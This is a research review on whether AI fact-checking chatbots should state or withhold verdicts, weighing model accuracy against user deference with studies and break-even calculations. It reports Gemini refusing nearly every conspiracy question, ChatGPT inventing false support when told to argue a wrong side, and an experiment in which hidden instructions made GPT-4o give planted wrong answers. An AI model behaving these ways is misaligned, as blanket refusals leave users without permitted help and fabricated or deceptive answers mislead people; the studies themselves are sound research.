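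Neither the low scores nor the high ones can be used as estimates of *a*. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact says "Mostly False" gets no credit, despite picking the right side. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3, a much older model, was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only labels were true and false. The scores near 0.9 are too high because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model only had to copy it. Even without the summaries, the GPT models with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in about 45% of their answers. Finding a published fact-check helps with old claims but not with ones that nobody has checked.

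Newer models do well without being given evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from a collection of published fact-checks. Claude matched the fact-checkers on 81% of them when it saw only the claim, and on 87% when it also saw the right evidence. When a simple word-matching search chose the evidence, accuracy fell to 38%. On 55 claims about climate science, accuracy was 69% with the claim only, 71% with the right evidence and 60% with evidence chosen by the search. With so few claims, chance could move the 81% by about ten points either way. Some of the fact-checks may also have been in Claude's training data.

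Accuracy also depends on what share of the claims are true. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and a rating above a cut-off counted as a verdict of false. The model was right on 92% of the false or mostly false claims but 52% of the true or mostly true ones. Because 91% of the claims were false, its overall accuracy was about 89%, slightly worse than answering "false" every time. If people asked about true and false claims equally often, the model would be right 72% of the time.

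Tests that use only falsehoods have the same problem, because a chatbot that rejected everything would pass them. In one such test, in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Results from another looked better by August, when Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread.

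Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a broader test in which British fact-checkers asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions. Their errors were to give outdated figures or to present a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

Some tests also count a withheld verdict as a wrong one. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 1,390 fake claims alongside evidence that contradicted them. It called 83% of them fake, 10.6% ambiguous and 0.2% real. Counting every response other than "fake" as an error gives an accuracy of 83%, but *a* covers only the verdicts an AI gives, and GPT-5.2 was right 99.7% of the time when it chose between real and fake. These cases were easy because the evidence settled them. On election questions, the models in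 *Polistemics* (2026) also did well overall but handled inconclusive evidence badly.

### Which figures come closest

The figures differ because the tests score different things. Some score a single detail from a news story, and others score whether an entire answer is free of errors, the choice of one label out of six, or a true-or-false verdict. Tests that compare true-or-false verdicts with those of fact-checkers come closest to measuring *a*, because they use disputed claims and don't count incidental errors. They suggest an *a* of very roughly 70% to 90% for models from 2026, which also fits the 80% to 91% accuracy of the fact-checking chatbots in an experiment by He, Horne and Nevo.

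That range applies to claims that fact-checkers chose to examine and were able to settle. Models released since these tests probably do better on the same claims. Accuracy is likely to be lower on new disputes, where no published fact-check exists and the evidence is thin.

### Who decides which answer is correct

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and on a disputed question one side may distrust whoever wrote it. DeVerna and colleagues rated websites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans), and PolitiFact scored −0.3. The score reflects who shares PolitiFact's articles, not how accurate they are, but a Republican who already distrusts PolitiFact is unlikely to accept a test that treats its verdicts as the truth.

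Forum AI tries to solve this problem by recruiting experts from both parties. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company says they don't always have to be non-partisan, but they must be able to present each side's arguments fairly. These experts still often disagreed about facts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.39 on whether claims were true and 0.72 on whether answers were politically neutral. Wilde and colleagues think most of the factual disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most".

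Even a dry factual question can have two defensible answers. A BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. The Stanford audit marked a chatbot wrong for repeating the English-language figure.

Readers who distrust a test's answer key will draw different conclusions from an AI's score. Suppose the key consists of fact-checkers' verdicts on 100 disputed true-or-false claims, the AI agrees with 80 of them, and a reader thinks the fact-checkers got 10 wrong. By that reader's count, the AI is right on 90 claims if all 10 errors are among the 20 where it disagreed with the fact-checkers, but on only 70 if all 10 are among the 80 where it agreed. If the reader thinks the fact-checkers got 30 wrong, the AI could be right on anywhere from 50 to 90.

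The lower ends of these ranges are more likely, because AI models learn from published fact-checks and will tend to repeat the mistakes in them. If users would be right 60% of the time on their own, an AI accuracy of 70% favours stating a verdict and 50% favours withholding it, assuming that users adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. Two people who accept the same formula and test result can therefore still disagree about what the AI should do.

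One way around this is to ask about disputes that later evidence settles. For example, researchers could ask an AI whether a new drug works and score its verdict once a large trial reports, though the AI has to answer before the result is public. Partisans may find such a result harder to reject than a fact-checker's opinion. But the answers can take years, by which time the model is obsolete, and the most stubborn disputes may never be settled. Wilde and colleagues instead judged claims by the information available on the day of the answer, which tests whether the AI was reasonable at the time, not whether it was right.

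Forecasting questions have similar advantages. The AI can't have read the result, and both sides can agree beforehand on what would count as a correct answer. A researcher could ask whether employment will fall in a state that is about to raise its minimum wage, instead of asking whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. But people who disagree about the wage's effect may predict the same employment figure, and that figure alone won't show what would have happened without the increase.

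A third approach is to look for agreement among people with different politics. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and an algorithm displays the notes that users who usually disagree rate as helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote about the same set of posts.

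Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI's notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes did slightly better than the human ones.

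This is evidence about helpfulness, not accuracy. Raters who disliked a note could tag it as incorrect, and they did so about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human ones (22.6%). The AI's advantage was in its sources and neutral wording. It had also skipped more than a third of the posts it retrieved, because they didn't seem misleading or the evidence was too weak.

Community Notes would also be a poor standard for measuring an AI's accuracy. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked the chatbot Grok about, and 84% had no note. X never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate, so an AI that called every post misleading would never contradict a displayed note. And if one side is wrong about a fact, a note that says so may not be displayed because that side rates it as unhelpful. Agreement across parties is therefore a good test of whether people will accept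 a verdict, but to test whether an AI's verdicts are true, it is better to use questions that have since been settled.

### What one average hides

Even with a perfect answer key, an overall accuracy figure can hide topics on which *a* is below *p*, especially when users' accuracy also varies by topic. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 questions, 80 about health and 20 about local voting rules. The chatbot does well on health but often gives voting rules that are out of date or apply somewhere else. Users do fairly well on voting rules on their own because the election office publishes them. Half of the users who disagree with a verdict adopt it.

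| | Health (80 questions) | Voting rules (20 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, *a* | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Baseline accuracy, *p* | 65% | 75% | 67% |
| Change in correct users per thousand | +125 | −75 | +85 |

If the AI withheld its verdict on the 20 questions about voting rules, the average gain over all hundred would rise from 85 to 100. But a small test could easily miss the difference between the topics. A test of 63 questions with the same mix would include about 13 on voting rules. An AI that is right on 60% of such questions would get at least ten of the 13 right about one time in six, and would then appear more accurate than its users.

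The Stanford audit was large enough to reveal a gap of this kind. Its average accuracy of 88.1% combined 79.3% in Hindi with 89% to 91% in each of the other five languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that even without the weakest chatbot, the other five got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues could not test human readers on the same questions in time, so the audit does not show whether *a* fell below *p* in any language.

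A gap in accuracy between true and false claims is harder to deal with than one between topics. A developer can tell a chatbot to withhold verdicts on voting rules but can't tell it to withhold them on true claims, because the chatbot would first have to identify which claims are true. GPT-5.4 mini is 89% accurate overall but 52% accurate on true claims. If users would recognise 60% of true claims as true, its verdicts on those claims would be worse than their own judgment.

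## What users believe when the verdict is withheld

A 60% chance of recognising a true claim is close to what people achieve in experiments. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries judged true and false news items. Fact-checkers had debunked most of the false items. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), participants gave true news an average rating of 0.60 and false news 0.36.

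If we read each rating as the chance that someone would call the item true, people judge about 60% of true items and 64% of false ones correctly, so *p* is about 62% when the two are equally common. This conversion is rough, since a rating of 0.6 may only express mild confidence. But experiments that required a plain answer gave similar results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people were right 59% of the time about claims that others had written to fool readers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people were right 61% to 63% of the time about contested COVID-19 claims.

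Pfänder and Altay use "discernment" to mean the gap between people's ratings of true and false news. It averaged 1.12 standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings), a large effect. People also leaned towards doubt. Their ratings were further from the right answer on true news (0.40 away) than on false news (0.36 away), so a correct verdict of "true" can remove slightly more error than a correct verdict of "false".

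People told true from false about equally well whichever party a story favoured, but they were more sceptical of stories that favoured the other party, whether true or false. A Republican who asks about a story that embarrasses Republicans therefore has a lower *p* than a Democrat if the story is true, and a higher *p* if it is false. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 American studies in which older adults, Democrats and more analytical thinkers were better at telling true news from false.

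For new disputes, 62% may be too high. Three of the articles took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, instead of using false stories that fact-checkers had already picked out. In those studies, people were worse at telling true stories from false ones and leaned towards believing the false ones. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed.

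### Facts that most people get wrong

An average near 60% can include questions that most people get wrong. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* cites surveys in which the public put the figure at 57% to 67%. In a 2013 survey, 42% of American adults thought that most scientists believed global warming was happening. When asked how many climate scientists agreed that humans were the cause, 22% of respondents said more than 80%, and 28% said they didn't know. If those who didn't know guessed at random whether more than 80% agreed, *p* would be about 36% (22% plus half of 28%).

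If users adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often, the break-even accuracy on that question is also 36%. An AI that was right 40% of the time on such questions would still help. It would help more if its developer reversed every verdict, because with two possible answers it would then be right 60% of the time. In practice, any AI that is right more than half the time does some good here. These questions are hard to recognise in advance, because a survey can show which answer most people give, but only someone who already knows the truth can tell that it is wrong.

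### What people do after the AI declines

Those figures describe people who answered immediately, but *p* also depends on whether users later search the web, ask another AI or keep their first view.

Searching online can make people more likely to believe a false story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans searched online before judging a news article. Searching made them 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In one experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

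Searching also raised the share who called true articles true, by 2 to 15 points. If true and false articles are equally common, and each extra answer of "true" counts as a gain on true articles and a loss on false ones, searching changed overall accuracy by between −2.5 and +2.2 points, depending on the experiment. This is approximate because participants could also say they couldn't tell. Sending people to a search engine therefore seems to do little for *p* on a balanced mix of recent stories, though it would help more if most of the stories they looked up were true.

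The harm was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable sites. For one false article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches containing that phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. Someone who searches for a claim in the words of the people spreading it may therefore find mostly pages by those people. The effect was still about as large three to six months after publication.

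A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. In it, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching for information about them, and the videos' average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants rated the videos low from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them. Aslett and colleagues' results deserve more weight because they come from thousands of people and cover true stories as well as false ones.

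People seem to learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched topics such as immigration and climate change, either with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

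Unlike Aslett and colleagues, both teams found that research helped, perhaps because reliable pages are easier to find on these long-debated topics than on a new false story. On such topics, a verdict adds little for a user who would otherwise look the matter up. But in all these experiments, the researchers told people to look things up. They did not measure how many people do so when a chatbot declines to answer, which is what *p* depends on.

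For example, suppose 58% of users are right at first. After the AI declines, half of them keep their first view, and three in ten search without becoming more accurate on average. The other two in ten ask another AI that is right 80% of the time, and half of those who disagree with it adopt its answer, so 69% of this group end up right. Overall, *p* is about 60%. If everyone asked the other AI, *p* would be 69%, the same as if the first AI had been equally accurate and stated its verdict. But if the other AI were right only half the time, only 54% of the users who asked it would end up right. The effect of withholding therefore depends partly on how accurate other companies' systems are and whether they withhold too.

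### What people infer from balance

If a chatbot gives each side an equal paragraph, a user may conclude that experts are evenly divided. Researchers call this false balance when most of the evidence or experts are on one side.

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, people estimated the share of climate scientists who agree about global warming, both before and after reading various messages. A message stating the scientific consensus raised the average estimate by 19.7 points, and a misleading message disputing the consensus lowered it by 9.0. Among people who read both, the average rose by only 0.5 points, hardly more than among people who read neither, although the two separate effects add up to a rise of about 11 points.

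Telling people how many experts take each side doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), every participant saw a complete count of the experts on a panel who favoured each side. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed, which gave them a less clear sense of how far the whole panel agreed. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, by the researcher who ran the experiments, calls such "weight of evidence" reporting "an imperfect remedy".

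In three experiments by Imundo and a colleague (2021), contrarian views on climate change also made people perceive less agreement among experts, even when presented alongside the consensus view. Reminding people of the broader consensus reduced the weight they gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University (2022). An AI could add such a reminder to a two-sided answer, but most users would probably take it as a verdict, because saying that nearly all experts accept a claim comes close to saying that it is true.

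These experiments mostly measured what people thought about experts, which can change much more than their view of the fact itself. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed an experiment on 755 Americans, some of whom saw a misleading petition against climate science. The petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 72% to 63%, but the average rating for belief that climate change is happening fell only from 4.32 to 4.20. The petition was outright misinformation, so a fair two-sided answer might have a smaller effect. False balance could therefore lower *p* substantially on a question about what experts think, but probably only slightly on the underlying question.

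### What people infer from silence

Users can also draw conclusions from the fact that an AI has not judged a claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far they should go:

odds that the claim is true after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

Suppose 50 of 100 claims are false, and an AI marks 45 of the false ones as false and says nothing about the other 55 claims. Of those 55, 50 are true, so a reader should be 91% confident that an unmarked claim is true. If the AI had marked only ten of the false claims, the reader should be 56% confident. Readers who don't know how thoroughly the AI checks can easily trust unmarked claims too much.

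In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites this as the implied truth effect. An AI that gives verdicts only when it is confident may likewise lead users to think that the claims it doesn't judge are accurate.

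A chatbot that says it is unsure may have a similar effect. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones. Belief in those two false headlines was 9 points higher among people who saw its answers than among people who saw no fact-checks.

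By Bayes' rule, "unsure" multiplied the odds that a headline was true by 6.5. But if participants had treated it as evidence of truth, their belief in the 13 true headlines should also have risen, and it did not rise detectably. They may have reacted to the wording, because ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible before adding that it had no information. The 9-point rise for false headlines could also reflect something peculiar to those stories, since there were only two.

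If an AI refuses every question on a topic and a user knows this, a refusal should not change how likely the user thinks a claim is to be true. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to refusing every question, giving a stock refusal where other chatbots usually countered the theory with facts. Users who don't know that the AI refuses all such questions may suspect that the company is hiding something, but these experiments tested missing labels and expressions of doubt, not flat refusals.

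### Trust after verdicts of true, false and unverifiable

Experiments by He and colleagues come closest to comparing a stated verdict with a withheld one in live conversation. The researchers recruited 705 Americans, 412 for one study and 293 for another. Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.1 with web search, opened with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable", then gave its reasons and sources. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked.

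The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot by changing its instructions and the news outlets it could search. In study 1, every participant used each version for four headlines. In study 2, participants chose one version, and most liberals and most conservatives picked the one that matched their politics.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
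|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. On false headlines, wrong verdicts had much less effect than correct ones. The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was in study 1, where a correct verdict of "true" raised trust less if both the headline and the chatbot seemed far from the participant's own views.

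If a correct verdict moves trust by *C* in the right direction and a wrong one moves it by *W* in the wrong direction, the expected improvement at accuracy *a* is *aC* − (1 − *a*)*W*. This is zero when *a* = *W*/(*C* + *W*). These averages put the break-even accuracy in study 1 at 0.96/(0.93 + 0.96), or 51%, for true headlines and 0.45/(0.78 + 0.45), or 37%, for false ones.

Those figures assume that withholding a verdict doesn't change trust, but an "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered it. Let *U* be the amount that withholding moves trust in the right direction, with a negative value if trust moves the wrong way. The break-even accuracy is then (*W* + *U*)/(*C* + *W*). In study 1, *U* is −0.63 for true headlines and +0.49 for false ones, because less trust in a false headline is an improvement.

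| Break-even accuracy | Study 1, against no change | Study 1, against "unverifiable" | Study 2, against no change | Study 2, against "unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 51% | 17% | 48% | 57% |
| False headlines | 37% | 76% | 24% | 83% |
| Equal mix of both | 45% | 41% | 40% | 66% |

Calling a false headline "unverifiable" lowered trust in it more than half as much as calling it "false" did, without the risk that a wrong verdict would raise trust in it. A stated verdict therefore has to be quite accurate to do better on false headlines. In study 1, "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines, and almost any verdict would have been better on average. The chatbots were at least 80% accurate on true headlines and at least 85% accurate on false ones, above every break-even figure in the table.

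The comparisons with "unverifiable" are much less reliable than the others because the researchers did not assign that verdict at random. The chatbot gave it when it found too little evidence, and people may have lost trust in those headlines because of the lack of evidence rather than the verdict. That might also explain why trust in true headlines fell in one study and rose in the other. Wrong verdicts were not random either, and probably went to unusual or confusing headlines. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering on their own.

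Trust can also change without changing *p*. A participant who moves from 1 to 2 on the scale still distrusts the headline, while one who moves from 2 to 4 has gone from distrusting it to trusting it. To estimate *p* directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same claims with or without a verdict, then ask both groups whether each claim is true.

### Comparing ways to withhold

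Si and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind in 2023, with 80 people. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claim, which is roughly the position of a user after a refusal. Each of the other groups also saw one of four things: ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, or both the paragraphs and that explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

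The table gives people's accuracy separately for claims ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it judged incorrectly, including for people who never saw its verdict. The overall figure for two-sided arguments is a weighted average of these two accuracies.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Break-even accuracy for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
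| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% | 70% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 74% | |

The last column shows how accurate an AI must be for its verdict to beat each alternative. Compared with the Wikipedia paragraphs, for example, the verdict gained 8 points where ChatGPT was right (87 − 79) and lost 19 where it was wrong (54 − 35), so it breaks even at 19/(19 + 8), or 70%. The verdict beat a bare claim by 15 points but beat the paragraphs by only 1. Someone who compares a verdict only with a refusal will therefore overestimate what the verdict itself contributes, since evidence alone could have produced most of the gain.

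The experiment had only 16 people in each group, so differences of a few points could be chance. ChatGPT has also improved since. If people still reacted to verdicts and paragraphs as they did then, an AI that was right 90% of the time would lead them to be right about 82% of the time with a verdict, compared with 77% with the paragraphs. But better AI might also find better evidence, which would raise the 77%.

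Arguments for both sides helped people more than the research on false balance might suggest. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, and had two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers over three rounds. Participants could question either side. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points in both groups. When a single copy argued for an answer that was correct half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

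The results may differ partly because these arguments contained evidence that people could compare, and in the debates each side could rebut the other. The false-balance experiments gave people short statements or comments and mainly measured how much they thought experts agreed. A two-sided answer is more likely to raise *p* if it lets users see that one case is weaker. An answer that only reports that people disagree may leave *p* unchanged or lower it.

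Two-sided arguments have a weakness, though, which may grow as AI improves. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT sometimes conceded the right answer when asked to argue for the wrong one, so both arguments supported the same answer. People cited this agreement in about 27% of the reasons they gave. At other times ChatGPT invented support. When asked to defend a false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he did, although he ranked fifth. An AI that could argue equally well for either side would give users fewer clues to the truth, unless it also refused to make things up.

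Balanced answers can also change people's views. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them. The study had 83 participants and used a topic on which people took sides for or against, so it doesn't show whether their beliefs became more accurate, only that starting beliefs are a poor proxy for *p*.

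Giving evidence without a conclusion looks like the best of the three ways to withhold a verdict. *Just the Facts* (2026) offers indirect support from experiments in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The AI's effect dropped sharply when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, but not detectably when it framed the exchange as a debate or announced that it was trying to persuade. Most of the effect seems to come from evidence. But the AI argued for a conclusion in every version, so the result doesn't show that people would have reached that conclusion by themselves.

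An AI that withholds its verdict still has to choose which evidence to present. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an answer containing only true facts can still mislead by leaving some out or picking unusual examples. If an AI presents nine studies against a claim and one for it, most readers will infer a verdict, and if it picks five of each to look neutral, it creates false balance. Stray also warns against training an AI to have no effect on people's views, since it would then have to avoid repeating any good argument. Stating a probability would make the AI's judgment explicit, but users would no longer be working from the evidence alone.

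Evidence also takes longer to use. People in Si and colleagues' experiment spent 2.5 minutes on each claim when given the Wikipedia paragraphs and 1 minute when given the explanation that included a verdict. The researchers paid them to judge the claims, but chatbot users are not paid and may skip ten paragraphs of evidence. Those who do are in much the same position as users who got a refusal, so *p* for them would be closer to 59% than to 73%.

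## How far users defer and whether they can tell right verdicts from wrong ones

Users who skip ten paragraphs of evidence may still read a one-line verdict. Its effect depends on *H*, the rate at which disagreeing users adopt right verdicts, and *F*, the rate at which they adopt wrong ones. Both are harder to measure than an AI's accuracy, because researchers have to find out what people would have believed without the verdict.

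### Three ways to measure adoption

The most direct method is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and ask again. *H* is the share of wrong first answers that people change after a right verdict, and *F* is the share of right first answers that they change after a wrong one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls *H* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *F* "relative self-reliance". It also defines a "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer, but this doesn't show whether they switch more often when the AI is right. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 20 times, and the AI is right in 14 of those cases. The first person switches in 7 of the 14 and in 3 of the other 6. The second switches in 10 of the 14 and in none of the other 6. Both have a switch fraction of 50%, but only the second can tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

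*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides *H* by *F* to get an "appropriate reliance ratio", the reciprocal of the ratio in the break-even formula. Labels in this field are a poor guide to what a researcher measured. When a user switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance", according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

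Asking twice probably understates adoption, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it. The method also requires everyone to have an initial answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* explicitly assumes that people can make their own prediction about each case, but many people ask a chatbot because they can't.

Random assignment avoids both problems. Researchers give some people no AI and others an AI whose verdicts are randomly right or wrong. Right verdicts should raise accuracy by (1 − *p*)*H* and wrong ones should lower it by *pF*, so dividing the gain by 1 − *p* gives *H* and dividing the loss by *p* gives *F*. Randomizing the AI's errors also keeps them from clustering on the hardest questions, as they would in ordinary use. But the method measures only net changes, and *F* depends on which wrong answers the researchers choose.

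Measuring deference requires a comparison group that answers without AI, because people who agree with a verdict may already have believed it. If 60% of people know the truth and nobody defers, people will still agree with 60% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) randomly assigned right and wrong AI answers to factual questions, but every participant saw an answer. One of its main measures was how often people agreed with the answer, and that measure alone can't separate deference from prior belief.

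For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate the weight on advice:

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a city has 200,000 residents, hears 300,000 from an AI and settles on 230,000, the weight given to the advice is 0.3. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved three tenths of the way or that three people in ten adopted the advice completely. On a yes-or-no question, the first pattern might not change any answers. The measure also becomes unreliable when the advice is very close to the first estimate.

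When the answer is a number, people can get closer to the truth by moving toward an AI's estimate that is less accurate than their own, which can't happen when there are only two possible answers. If the city has 240,000 residents, the AI's figure was further off than the person's, yet the compromise is closer than either. The break-even accuracies in these models therefore shouldn't be applied to numerical questions, such as the size of a population or budget.

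### Planted errors in reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an appealing wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

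In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the appealing wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong.

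Shaw and Nave round these differences to a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. For an AI with accuracy *a*, the expected change is then 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*), which is zero at

*a* = 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5%

The unrounded figures give 36%. Either way, the break-even accuracy is well below the 46% that people achieved alone, so an AI somewhat worse than them at the puzzles could still have helped. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it did about 5 points better overall than people without it. Deference produced both the gain and the loss, and the gain was larger, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research for managers, describes the danger as "deference to AI".

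The third experiment tested whether people defer more wisely when they have a reason to be careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows *H* and *F* calculated from the results.

| | Solved without AI | Solved, AI right | Solved, AI wrong | *H* | *F* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
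| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% | 36% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% | 53% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot, incentives and feedback raised the rate at which they rejected its wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Judging by the table, this seems to be because people given incentives and feedback also solved far more puzzles without help, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will naturally reject the chatbot's answer of 10. Shaw and Nave instead take the increase as evidence of better discrimination. But relative to what people would have done alone, *H* and *F* hardly changed, while *p* rose, and the break-even accuracy rose with it. These estimates are rough, since each person in the third experiment solved only one puzzle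 without the chatbot, and chance could move *H* or *F* by ten points or more.

The practical difference was still large. A chatbot that was right half the time raised accuracy by about 7 points among people without incentives and lowered it by about 1 point among people with them. Time pressure had the opposite effect from incentives. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 47% to 33%, so people in a hurry can gain from a less accurate AI than people with more time can.

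Shaw and Nave also report that people who consulted the chatbot in the first experiment followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates look like *H* and *F*, but they include people who would have given the same answer without the chatbot. The planted errors were the mistakes people most often make, so many who followed a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake on their own.

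*H* and *F* are low in the table because people consulted the chatbot on only about 53% of the puzzles. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those who didn't, *H* was about 85% and *F* about 59% among people who consulted it. These rates are the better guide to what happens when someone asks an AI a question. Their ratio is nearly the same as in the table, so the break-even accuracy stays at about 37%.

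Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

### From puzzles to disputed facts

The 37.5% figure is for puzzles that fewer than half of people solve. People judge about 62% of news items correctly without help. Combining that baseline with the ratios of *F* to *H* in the table gives a break-even accuracy of 50% to 52%.

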